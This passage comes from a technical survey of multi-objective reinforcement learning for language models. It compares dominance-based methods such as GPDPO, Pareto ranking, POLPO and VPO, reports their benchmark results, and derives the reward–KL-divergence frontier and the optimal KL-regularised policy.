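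Liu, Liu and colleagues tested the method on API-Bank, a benchmark of tool-calling questions. With rewards for correct calls and longer reasoning, the hard rule beat the better of GRPO and GDPO by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points on three models. With a third reward for format, the softer rule led by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The standard deviations over five runs were mostly between 1 and 5 points, so each lead is weak evidence on its own, but the method led in all six comparisons. GDPO beat GRPO on accuracy in only four of the six.

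They also trained Qwen2.5-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness. The hard rule gave an average score of 5.70 over three test sets, compared with 5.60 for GDPO and 5.43 for GRPO. The reward models that produced these scores also supplied the training rewards.

### Recovering comparisons from dropped responses

The hard rule may keep or drop the same response depending on which other responses are in its group. In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept a set of responses fixed and enlarged the group around them from 4 to 64. The rule's decision changed for 16% of the responses with two rewards and for 27% with three. When they kept the group at four and replaced the other responses, the decision changed for 9% with two rewards and 16% with three.

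Many dropped responses were also useful. With two rewards, 23% of them contained exactly the right tool calls, and 88% either dominated another response in the group or were dominated by one. With three rewards, the figures were 27% and 87%.

Suppose the wasp group consists of A, C, D and E, where E is the referral to a pest controller and scores (3, 10). The group averages 4 for helpfulness and 5.75 for harmlessness. E is below average on helpfulness and above average on harmlessness, so the hard rule drops it, even though it dominates both C and D. The rule also drops A and C. Only D remains, and training makes it less likely.

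GPDPO keeps the hard rule but adds a loss for every dominating pair that includes a dropped response. If $y^+$ dominates $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[u(y^+)-u(y^-)]\big),$$

where $u(y)$ compares the current policy with the policy that sampled the group. It is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities for each token, averaged over the response. Here $\beta$ only scales the comparison and is not a price on KL divergence. Only dropped responses receive this extra update, so in the example E becomes more likely and C less likely, while D serves as a fixed point of comparison. The method needs no extra samples or reward evaluations.

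Xu and colleagues report the following accuracies on API-Bank:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, two rewards | Qwen3-1.7B, three rewards | Qwen3-4B, two rewards | Qwen3-4B, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.5% | 59.8% | 64.8% | 64.2% |
| GDPO | 61.0% | 61.1% | 65.5% | 62.3% |
| GD²PO | 62.5% | 62.5% | 64.7% | 63.3% |
| GPDPO | 65.0% | 63.3% | 66.0% | 65.3% |

GPDPO leads in every column, but each figure comes from a single evaluation of one training run. The benchmark has 597 questions, so its leads over the next-best method amount to 3 to 15 questions. Given how much results varied between runs in the GD²PO experiments, the smaller leads could easily be due to chance.

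A more informative test kept the extra loss but ranked responses by summed reward instead of dominance. On the smaller model with two rewards, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.8%, slightly below GD²PO. This suggests that the benefit comes from using dominance to choose the pairs, not just from having more pairs. Requiring a response to be strictly better on every reward lowered accuracy to 63.5%, probably because it left fewer pairs to learn from.

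### Sorting a group into ranks

Dominance can also replace the summed reward. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, train agents that can call a Python interpreter or a search engine. One reward is for the right answer and the other is for efficiency. The efficiency reward falls as the number of calls rises above the fewest used in any successful attempt at the task so far.

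Training has two stages. The first maximises a weighted sum, multiplied by a factor that grows when new results increase the hypervolume. The second sorts each group of attempts by dominance. Attempts that no other attempt dominates get rank 1. The method then sets them aside, gives rank 2 to the attempts that nothing dominates among the rest, and continues until every attempt has a rank. With $N$ ranks in the group, an attempt of rank $\rho$ gets the advantage

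$$A = N - \rho + 1 + \beta\,(\hat r - 0.5),$$

where $\hat r$ is the attempt's weighted reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within its rank. Since $\beta$ is at most 1 here, the weights can separate attempts of the same rank but cannot lift an attempt above one with a better rank.

In the original wasp group, the method gives A, B and C rank 1 and D rank 2. With equal weights and $\beta = 1$, the advantages are 2.5 for A and C, 1.5 for B and 1 for D. The method therefore puts A and C above D, although neither dominates D. If every attempt in a group has rank 1, only the weighted sum distinguishes the attempts.

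On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 80.0% with an average of 0.9 tool calls. Training with GRPO for accuracy alone gave 77.8% with 2.1 calls, and adding a reward for efficiency gave 74.0% with 1.3. When Li and colleagues replaced the ranks with ordinary GRPO advantages, accuracy fell to 77.0% and calls rose to 1.0. On Natural Questions, which requires searching for answers, the same change reduced accuracy from 48.0% to 46.9%, still above the 44.4% of the best competing method. The ranks therefore seem to help, but they account for only part of the lead on Natural Questions.

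### Leaving incomparable responses unranked

POLPO (partial-order likelihood policy optimization) avoids the extra comparisons that ranks introduce. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, designed it for tasks with several pass-or-fail checks, such as the tests for a program. They illustrate it with three programs and three tests:

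- $y_1$ passes the first two tests: (1, 1, 0).
- $y_2$ passes only the third: (0, 0, 1).
- $y_3$ passes only the first: (1, 0, 0).

Program $y_1$ dominates $y_3$, and $y_2$ is incomparable with both. Sorting into ranks would put $y_2$ above $y_3$, and counting passed tests would put $y_1$ above $y_2$. POLPO trains the model only to rank $y_1$ above $y_3$.

As in DPO, each response has a score that measures how much likelier the policy has made it:

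$$s_i = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

The scores determine a probability for every complete ranking through the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items. The model fills a ranking from the top, and at each place it picks one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to $e^{s_i}$. Three of the six possible rankings put $y_1$ before $y_3$. Writing $a_i$ for $e^{s_i}$ and $S$ for $a_1+a_2+a_3$, their probabilities are:

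| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| $y_1, y_2, y_3$ | $\dfrac{a_1}{S}\cdot\dfrac{a_2}{a_2+a_3}$ |
| $y_1, y_3, y_2$ | $\dfrac{a_1}{S}\cdot\dfrac{a_3}{a_2+a_3}$ |
| $y_2, y_1, y_3$ | $\dfrac{a_2}{S}\cdot\dfrac{a_1}{a_1+a_3}$ |

The first two add up to $a_1/S$. Adding the third gives

$$\frac{a_1}{S}\left(1+\frac{a_2}{a_1+a_3}\right) = \frac{a_1}{S}\cdot\frac{S}{a_1+a_3} = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_3}}.$$

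The score of $y_2$ cancels, so training on this group raises $s_1$ relative to $s_3$ exactly as DPO would for that pair, with no direct update to $y_2$.

In general, POLPO maximises the total probability of all rankings consistent with the dominance relations in a group. This differs from applying DPO to each pair separately. If $y_1$ dominates both $y_2$ and $y_3$, and all three scores are equal, the probability that $y_1$ comes first is 1/3. Treating the two comparisons as independent would give 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

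The difference can change which responses training favours. Suppose one program passes three tests, another passes two of those three, and a third passes one of those two. If their scores start equal, separate DPO losses leave the middle program's score unchanged, because it wins one comparison and loses one. POLPO changes the three scores in the proportions 2/3, 1/6 and −5/6, so the middle program's score rises slightly. Calculating the likelihood exactly added less than 0.1% to training time in the coding experiments, which used eight responses per prompt.

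### How well POLPO works

Yamashita and colleagues first used a small task based on FizzBuzz, a standard programming exercise. The program must return "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and otherwise the input itself. The policy fills in three branches, each with a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three words, which allows about 5.5 million programs. Only two of them pass all 60 tests for the usual divisors, 3 and 5.

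In all five runs for each of three pairs of divisors, POLPO reached a 0.9 probability of writing a correct program, after about 96,000 to 100,000 samples on average. GRPO with an all-pass reward, which is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, never reached that probability in 512,000 samples. It learns nothing until it samples a correct program. GRPO with a pass-rate reward, the share of tests passed, reached it in three of the five runs for two of the pairs and in one of the five for the other.

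For divisors 3 and 11, the only input up to 60 that requires "FizzBuzz" is 33. After about 154,000 samples, the pass-rate policy passed 98% of tests on average but handled 33 correctly only 0.03% of the time. POLPO's policy handled it correctly 99% of the time. A likely explanation is that a program that gets 33 right but many other inputs wrong has a low pass rate, so GRPO trains against it. POLPO is less likely to train against such a program because no program that fails on 33 can dominate it.

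The next experiments used language models on two sets of Python problems, MBPP and APPS. The figures are the percentage of problems for which the model's program passed every test. The MBPP figures are averages over three training runs, and the APPS figures come from a single run.

| Method | MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B | MBPP, Qwen3-4B | APPS, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.0 | 62.4 | 20.5 |
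| GRPO, all-pass reward | 41.5 | 66.5 | 23.6 |
| GRPO, pass-rate reward | 42.5 | 66.6 | 23.3 |
| REINFORCE++, all-pass reward | 40.3 | 64.8 | 24.3 |
| GDPO | 36.5 | 66.6 | 23.4 |
| GRPO, advantages from dominance | 40.5 | 66.2 | – |
| DPO on dominating pairs | 39.7 | 66.3 | 21.7 |
| GraphDPO | 41.3 | 65.9 | 21.8 |
| POLPO's likelihood, pass-rate order | 42.0 | 67.4 | – |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 | 25.9 |

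REINFORCE++ normalises rewards over the whole batch instead of within each group, and GraphDPO contrasts each response with all the responses it dominates. On MBPP, none of the three methods that used dominance without POLPO's likelihood beat GRPO with either reward. POLPO's likelihood with responses ordered by pass rate instead of dominance did about as well as GRPO on the smaller model and slightly better on the larger one. Combining dominance with the likelihood did best, but on the larger model its lead over the pass-rate order was half a point, and the standard deviation for the pass-rate order was 2.1 points.

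The results were different for instruction following. Each IFM5 prompt has one to five constraints that a program can check, such as required content or formatting. The figures are the percentage of responses that satisfied every constraint, averaged over three runs of Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Overall | 1 constraint | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.1 | 56.1 | 29.9 | 18.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
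| GRPO, all-pass reward | 56.4 | 90.7 | 65.9 | 45.8 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| GRPO, pass-rate reward | 57.1 | 90.1 | 66.0 | 48.7 | 28.8 | 20.5 |
| GDPO | 56.8 | 89.1 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.4 | 20.7 |
| GraphDPO | 59.6 | 91.2 | 69.0 | 52.0 | 31.0 | 24.4 |
| DPO on dominating pairs | 61.0 | 92.4 | 69.3 | 53.4 | 34.6 | 25.2 |
| POLPO | 61.3 | 92.1 | 69.7 | 54.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 |

Here DPO on dominating pairs scored about four points higher than GRPO, and POLPO's likelihood added only 0.3 points, less than the 0.6-point standard deviation for DPO. On a second instruction-following benchmark, MulDimIF, POLPO scored 90.1%, GraphDPO 89.7% and pass-rate GRPO 89.1%. So dominance helped in both areas, but the new likelihood clearly helped only in coding.

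### When dominance has little to teach

When no response in a group dominates another, POLPO makes no update and GPDPO adds nothing to GD²PO. Such groups become more common with more objectives. If the objectives are independent and continuous, a group of eight contains an average of 14 comparable pairs (pairs in which one response dominates the other) for two objectives, 1.75 for five and 0.05 for ten, so about 95% of groups would have none at ten objectives. With ten independent pass-or-fail tests that each response passes half the time, the average is about three pairs.

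Experiments so far only partly support the expectation that dominance helps less as developers add objectives. When Xu and colleagues added a third reward, GPDPO's lead over GD²PO shrank from 2.5 to 0.8 points on the smaller model but grew from 1.3 to 2.0 on the larger one. On IFM5, POLPO's lead over pass-rate GRPO was 2.0 points with one constraint and 5.7 with five. These tasks have few objectives, and one response can usually satisfy them all.

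A correct program passes every test, so tests conflict only when comparing the imperfect programs that the policy samples during training. POLPO can leave these conflicts unresolved because passing every test dominates all other outcomes. Helpfulness and harmlessness may have no such dominant outcome. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that these two rewards conflicted throughout training, while the conflict between rewards in tool calling often faded.

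With equal weights, the methods treat the original wasp group as follows:

| Method | A (10, 0) | B (4, 4) | C (0, 10) | D (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the sum, GDPO | Raises | Lowers slightly | Raises | Lowers |
| GD²PO (hard rule), GPDPO | Drops | Lowers slightly | Drops | Lowers |
| Pareto ranking | Raises most | Raises | Raises most | Raises least |
| POLPO | No direct update | Raises | No direct update | Lowers |

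Only POLPO makes B more likely and D less likely without rewarding either extreme. But it doesn't rank B above A, the dangerous instructions, or make A less likely in this group. A developer who wants either still needs a comparison rule, such as a floor or a product. None of the experiments with Pareto ranking, GPDPO or POLPO tested helpfulness against harmlessness. In the experiments with tool-using agents, accuracy and efficiency mostly improved together.

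### Training for a set of different answers

Vector Policy Optimization (VPO), from May 2026, keeps the conflict open for a different purpose. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues designed it for systems that generate many candidates and then search for the best. The model writes three answers in a row, so that it can make each one different from those before it. Training then rewards the whole set $Y$:

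$$R(Y) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{y\in Y}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot r(x,y)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is a random weight vector, with all weightings equally likely. Three copies of A would earn 5 on average, while A and C together earn 7.5, because one of them does well under any weighting. Adding B earns nothing more, since no weighting makes it the best of the three. VPO therefore rewards only the trade-offs that a weighted sum can select, and ignores compromises like B even though nothing in the group dominates them.

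The table gives the best score among 3 candidates and among 30, using one fixed weighted sum per task. The Max@k method trains directly for the best score among several samples.

| Task | GRPO, 3 / 30 | Max@k, 3 / 30 | VPO, 3 / 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from several texts (MuSiQue) | 0.711 / 0.728 | 0.757 / 0.802 | 0.742 / 0.832 |
| Maze | 0.432 / 0.432 | 0.526 / 0.577 | 0.512 / 0.593 |
| Chains of reasoning (EUREQA) | 0.212 / 0.236 | 0.206 / 0.237 | 0.213 / 0.279 |
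| Tool calling (ToolRL) | 0.921 / 0.925 | 0.940 / 0.954 | 0.897 / 0.952 |

GRPO gains little from more candidates because its candidates are nearly identical. VPO gains more and has the best score with 30 candidates on three of the four tasks, even though GRPO was trained on the same weighted sum used for scoring. On MuSiQue, GRPO and GDPO still scored lower than VPO when they were trained with three times as many samples. With three candidates, they scored 0.763 and 0.765, compared with VPO's 0.779 in the same set of runs. In the maze, however, the untrained model scored 0.714 with 30 candidates, higher than every trained model.

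Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also tried a steerable model that takes the weights as input. In the maze, the weights did not affect its behavior, and it scored 0.205 with every setting they tried.

VPO is a poor choice when a user sees only one answer. On competitive programming problems, models trained with GRPO solved more with a single attempt, and those trained with VPO overtook them only as the number of attempts grew. VPO also needs objectives that rank responses differently. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat prompts, five reward scores rose and fell almost together, and VPO's best candidates were no better than those from training on a single combined reward.

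## Task reward and KL divergence as two objectives

Most of the comparisons so far scored policies on their rewards alone, although a policy with more reward may simply have moved further from the reference policy. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) therefore describes training with even one reward as a multi-objective problem, with reward to raise and KL divergence to lower, and warns against looking only at the reward. Taken literally, this description gives each policy a vector with two entries,

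$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r],\ -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

with a minus sign so that higher is better in both.

### Dominance between reward and KL divergence

A policy cannot dominate another that has lower KL divergence from the reference policy. The reference policy has zero divergence from itself, so no other policy dominates it, however bad its answers are. During training, reward and divergence usually rise together. When they do, neither an earlier nor a later snapshot of the model dominates the other, so the developer cannot use dominance to decide when to stop.

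Pareto dominance can show that a policy diverges from the reference policy more than its reward requires. Suppose the reference policy solves a mathematics problem 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. One fine-tuned policy always gives the same correct response, which the reference policy gives 1% of the time. Its reward is 1 and its KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. Another policy samples from the reference policy until it gets a correct response. This makes every correct response five times as likely as before, so the second policy dominates the first because its reward is also 1 but its divergence is only ln 5, or about 1.61.

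### Why the frontier is concave

The reward–KL frontier gives the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve at each amount of KL divergence. Its shape follows from what happens when a developer mixes two policies at random. The expected reward of the mixture is exactly the average of the two, as with any expected reward. The KL divergence is at most the average:

$$\mathrm{KL}(t\pi_1+(1-t)\pi_2\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le t\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+(1-t)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

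The KL divergence is the sum over all responses $y$ of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,z\log z$, where $z = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The function $z\log z$ is convex, so its value at an average is no higher than the average of its values.

In the mathematics example, one of the best policies is right 93.2% of the time at a divergence of 1.266. Flipping a fair coin to choose between that policy and the reference policy gives a mixture with a success rate of 56.6%. The mixture's divergence is 0.323, which is lower than 0.633, the average of the two policies' divergences.

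On a graph of reward against KL divergence, the frontier therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points, which makes it concave. A concave curve has a tangent at every point, with the rest of the curve on or below it. If the tangent has slope $\beta$, the point where it touches the curve maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The usual training objective is a weighted sum of task reward and negative KL divergence from the reference policy, with $\beta$ as the weight on the KL term. By varying $\beta$, a developer can in principle reach the whole Pareto frontier except its two ends, which the optimal policy only approaches. It approaches the reference policy as $\beta$ grows, and the maximum-reward policy closest to the reference policy as $\beta$ goes to zero.

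The KL term also breaks ties between policies. On the Pareto front of average rewards, equal weights gave response A, response C and every mixture of them the same score. Fan (2026) points out in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* that the penalised objective is strictly concave in the policy, so each positive $\beta$ has exactly one best policy.

### The best policy for a given β

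That policy has a simple formula:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It multiplies the reference probability of each response by an amount that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* derives the formula with a Lagrange multiplier. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a shorter proof that starts from the answer. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

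$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Substituting this into the objective for an arbitrary policy $\pi$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi_\beta$ is the unique best policy. Any other policy $\pi$ scores lower by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$.

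DPO's loss also comes from the equation for the reward. DPO treats $\beta$ times the logarithm of the probability ratio as the reward. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt.

Under this formula, responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. If one response's reward is higher than another's by $\Delta$, its probability relative to the other increases by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. A response with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability. As Yamashita and colleagues note, multiplying the reward and $\beta$ by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. A $\beta$ of 0.1 with rewards from 0 to 1 is therefore equivalent to a $\beta$ of 1 with rewards from 0 to 10, so comparing $\beta$ values between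 papers means little without knowing their reward scales.

The slope of the frontier at $\pi_\beta$ is $\beta$. A small step along the frontier from $\pi_\beta$ changes the reward by $\Delta R$ and the KL divergence by $\Delta K$. Because $\pi_\beta$ maximizes the objective, $\Delta R-\beta\,\Delta K=0$ to a first approximation. At this rate, one more unit of KL divergence along the frontier would add $\beta$ units of reward.

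### A worked example

For a reward of 0 or 1, the frontier has a closed form, which Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out. If the reference policy is right with probability $p$, the best policy's success rate $q$ and KL divergence $K$ are

$$q=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}},\qquad K=q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

In the mathematics example, $p$ is 0.2. The last column gives the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which is necessary for the next part of the argument.

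| β | Success rate | KL(π_β‖π_ref) | KL(π_ref‖π_β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 40.5% | 0.109 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 64.9% | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| 0.25 | 93.2% | 1.266 | 1.661 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | ln 5 ≈ 1.609 | Infinite |

The row for $\beta=0.5$ comes from multiplying the reference policy's odds of being right, 1 to 4, by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7.39. This gives odds of 1.85 to 1, or a probability of 64.9%.

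The returns diminish quickly. The first 0.109 units of divergence raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, while the last 0.34 units raise it by 7. Between $\beta=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the success rate rises by 0.244 and the divergence by 0.365, so the average slope is 0.67, which lies between the two values of $\beta$, as expected.

Increasing the KL divergence beyond ln 5 cannot raise the reward, because at ln 5 the policy is the reference policy restricted to correct responses, which is always right. Many other policies are also always right, including one that repeats a single correct response. With no KL penalty they all score equally, but Dymetman proves that the restricted reference policy is the closest of them to the reference policy, and that $\pi_\beta$ approaches it as $\beta$ shrinks. In general, the smallest divergence that guarantees success is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the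 reference policy's probability of answering correctly, so a problem that the reference policy solves one time in a million needs a divergence of 13.8.

### Dividing the divergence between prompts

With many prompts, the objective is an average of separate problems, one per prompt, all with the same $\beta$. Using the same $\beta$ also divides a given average KL divergence among the prompts in the way that maximizes average reward. If the slope of reward with respect to KL divergence were 0.8 on one prompt and 0.3 on another equally common prompt, moving a little divergence from the second to the first would raise the average reward. The average stops improving only when the slopes are equal.

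Suppose half the prompts are like the mathematics problem and the reference policy answers each of the others correctly 80% of the time. At $\beta=0.5$, the success rates rise to 64.9% on the harder prompts and 96.7% on the easier ones. The average is 80.8%, at an average divergence of 0.299. If the developer instead capped the divergence on each prompt at 0.299, the harder prompts would reach only 55.1%. The easier ones would reach 100% at a divergence of 0.223, and further divergence could not improve them, so the average would be 77.6%.

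Allocating KL divergence efficiently across prompts can leave the policy almost unchanged on very hard ones. With $\beta=0.25$, a success rate of one in a million rises only to about one in 18,000. A developer who cares most about such prompts has a goal other than maximizing the average success rate.

One alternative goal is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that the best policy for pass@k has the same exponential form, but with a different effective $\beta$ for each prompt:

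$$\beta_{\text{eff}}(x)=\frac{\beta}{k\,(1-q^*(x))^{k-1}},$$

where $q^*(x)$ is that policy's own success rate on a single attempt. With $k=4$ and $\beta=0.5$, the effective value is 0.24 on a prompt with a success rate of 20% and 125 on one with a success rate of 90%. Pass@4 therefore concentrates the divergence on harder prompts, because a second correct attempt at an easy one adds nothing.

### How much reward the best policy gains

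The formula for $\pi_\beta$ also gives the exact gain in reward. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that for each prompt

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\big].$$

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. The proof takes the equation for the reward from the previous derivation and averages it twice:

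1. Averaging over responses from $\pi_\beta$ gives $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$.
2. Averaging over responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\beta)+\beta\log Z(x)$.
3. Subtracting the second from the first removes $\log Z(x)$ and leaves the identity.

In the row for $\beta=0.5$, the two divergences add up to 0.897. Half of that is 0.449, which equals the rise from 20% to 64.9%.

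The identity is exact and assumes nothing about how the rewards are distributed, but it isn't much use for prediction, because both divergences involve the policy that the developer has yet to train. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain using only the reference policy. For any second reward $r'$, which may be the same as $r$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r']-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r']=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(r',\ \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z(x)}\right).$$

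The fraction is the factor by which $\pi_\beta$ changes each response's probability, and its average under the reference policy is 1. In the example with $\beta=0.5$, it is 3.24 for correct responses and 0.44 for wrong ones. The covariance is $0.2\times3.24-0.2\times1$, which is again about 0.449. A developer can estimate the covariance before training by sampling responses from the reference policy and scoring them.

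Setting $r'$ to a reward that isn't being optimised lets us predict side effects of training. Suppose the reference policy answers the question about the wasps' nest with four responses equally often, scored for helpfulness and harmlessness as A (10, 0), B (4, 4), C (0, 10) and D (3, 3). If the developer optimises helpfulness alone with $\beta=5$, average helpfulness rises from 4.25 to 7.10, but average harmlessness falls from 4.25 to 1.96 because training makes the dangerous response A more likely.

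### The square-root law

Before these results, researchers usually described the gain as proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. This is exact when the reward has a Gaussian distribution under the reference policy. Let its variance be $\sigma^2$. Multiplying a Gaussian density by $e^{r/\beta}$ and normalising shifts the mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves the variance unchanged. The divergence is then $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ in both directions, and the identity gives

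$$\text{gain}=\beta\cdot 2\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}=\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the square root is an upper bound on the gain for other rewards if they have sub-Gaussian tails under the reference policy, meaning that extreme scores are no more common than under some Gaussian distribution. For a reward between 0 and 1, the bound is $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At a divergence of 1.266, the bound is 0.80, while the best policy in the mathematics example gains 0.73. In that example, no further gain is possible past a divergence of ln 5, but the bound keeps rising.

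The approximation works best close to the reference policy. For any bounded reward, the gain at small divergences is close to $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward, whatever its distribution. In the example $\sigma$ is 0.4, so a divergence of 0.01 should raise the success rate by 5.7 percentage points, and the actual increase is 5.8. The square root explains why the frontier is so steep at first. Because it appears for any bounded reward, a square-root curve early in training is weak evidence that the rewards are Gaussian.

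### When the network cannot represent the best policy

All of this assumes that the developer can choose any policy. A real network may be unable to represent $\pi_\beta$, and its achievable set may then not be convex, which would break the argument. Dymetman illustrates the problem with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, but the network chooses the last token after seeing only the middle one. The reference policy, which has no such restriction, produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time.

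This network can produce a correct sequence most easily by repeating one token. At $\beta=0.2$, the trained policy gives 97% of its probability to the three sequences that do so. At $\beta=0.1$, it gives 97% to a single sequence. An unrestricted policy would spread its probability over all nine correct sequences, with about half on the other six. So a small $\beta$, which in theory leads to the reference policy restricted to correct sequences, removes nearly all the variety in this network's output.

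Dymetman suggests measuring the distance to the target in the opposite direction, which penalises a policy for neglecting correct responses. Fan makes a related point about reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning, which imitates responses from the reference policy, each weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. This method has the same target, $\pi_\beta$, but minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi)$ instead of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. However, in the three-token example, the policy that best covers the correct sequences is right only 39% of the time, barely better than the reference policy. A network that cannot represent the ideal policy must lose either accuracy or variety, depending on the direction of the divergence.

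### Several rewards and KL divergence together

With $m$ rewards, each policy has a vector of $m+1$ entries: its average rewards and its KL divergence with a minus sign. Maximising a weighted sum of the rewards minus $\beta$ times the divergence gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{w_i}{\beta}\,r_i(x,y)\Big).$$

The weights and $\beta$ affect the policy only through the ratios $w_i/\beta$, so weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with $\beta=0.1$ give the same policy as weights of 5 and 5 with $\beta=1$. Dymetman notes that $1/\beta$ extends naturally to a vector with one entry per reward, whereas $\beta$ does not.

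Developers usually require the reward weights to add up to 1 and vary them at a fixed $\beta$, which covers only part of the full front. With two rewards, the full front is a surface, and a fixed $\beta$ gives one curve on it. The KL divergence generally varies along that curve.

Leaving the divergence out of a comparison can create false dominance. Suppose the reference policy answers the wasp question with D (3, 3) 80% of the time and with a careful answer that scores (6, 6) the other 20%. The developer gives both rewards a weight of 0.5 and trains two models:

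| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 3 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.109 |
| β = 1.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0.474 |

The second model dominates the first on rewards, even though both are optimal for their $\beta$ and neither comes from a better method. If KL divergence is counted as a third objective, neither model dominates, because the second also has higher divergence. A fair comparison of training methods has to match the models' divergence or report it alongside their rewards.

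Tan and colleagues instead subtract the full divergence penalty from each reward and define dominance on the results. This can change the comparison between, for example, a policy with rewards of (5, 5) at a divergence of 1 and another with rewards of (4, 4) at a divergence of 0.

| Comparison | First policy | Second policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and negative KL | (5, 5, −1) | (4, 4, 0) | Incomparable |
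| Penalised rewards, β = 0.5 | (4.5, 4.5) | (4, 4) | First dominates |
| Penalised rewards, β = 2 | (3, 3) | (4, 4) | Second dominates |

If one policy dominates another on all three entries, it also dominates on the penalised rewards, whatever the value of $\beta$. The reverse is false, because subtracting the penalty lets a higher reward make up for a larger divergence. The amount of reward that offsets a unit of divergence is the same for every reward, so the result depends on the rewards' scales. A penalty of 0.5 is small for a reward that runs from 0 to 10 but large for one that runs from 0 to 1.

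If the weights add up to 1, a weighted sum of the penalised rewards equals the weighted sum of the plain rewards minus one KL penalty, so training on either leads to the same policies. However, penalising each reward changes which trained policies count as better than others. At a fixed $\beta$, the Pareto front of penalised rewards is again one curve on the larger surface.

### A second objective, a limit or a prior

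Researchers disagree about what the KL term is for. Their answers lead to the same family of policies $\pi_\beta$ but suggest different ways to choose $\beta$.

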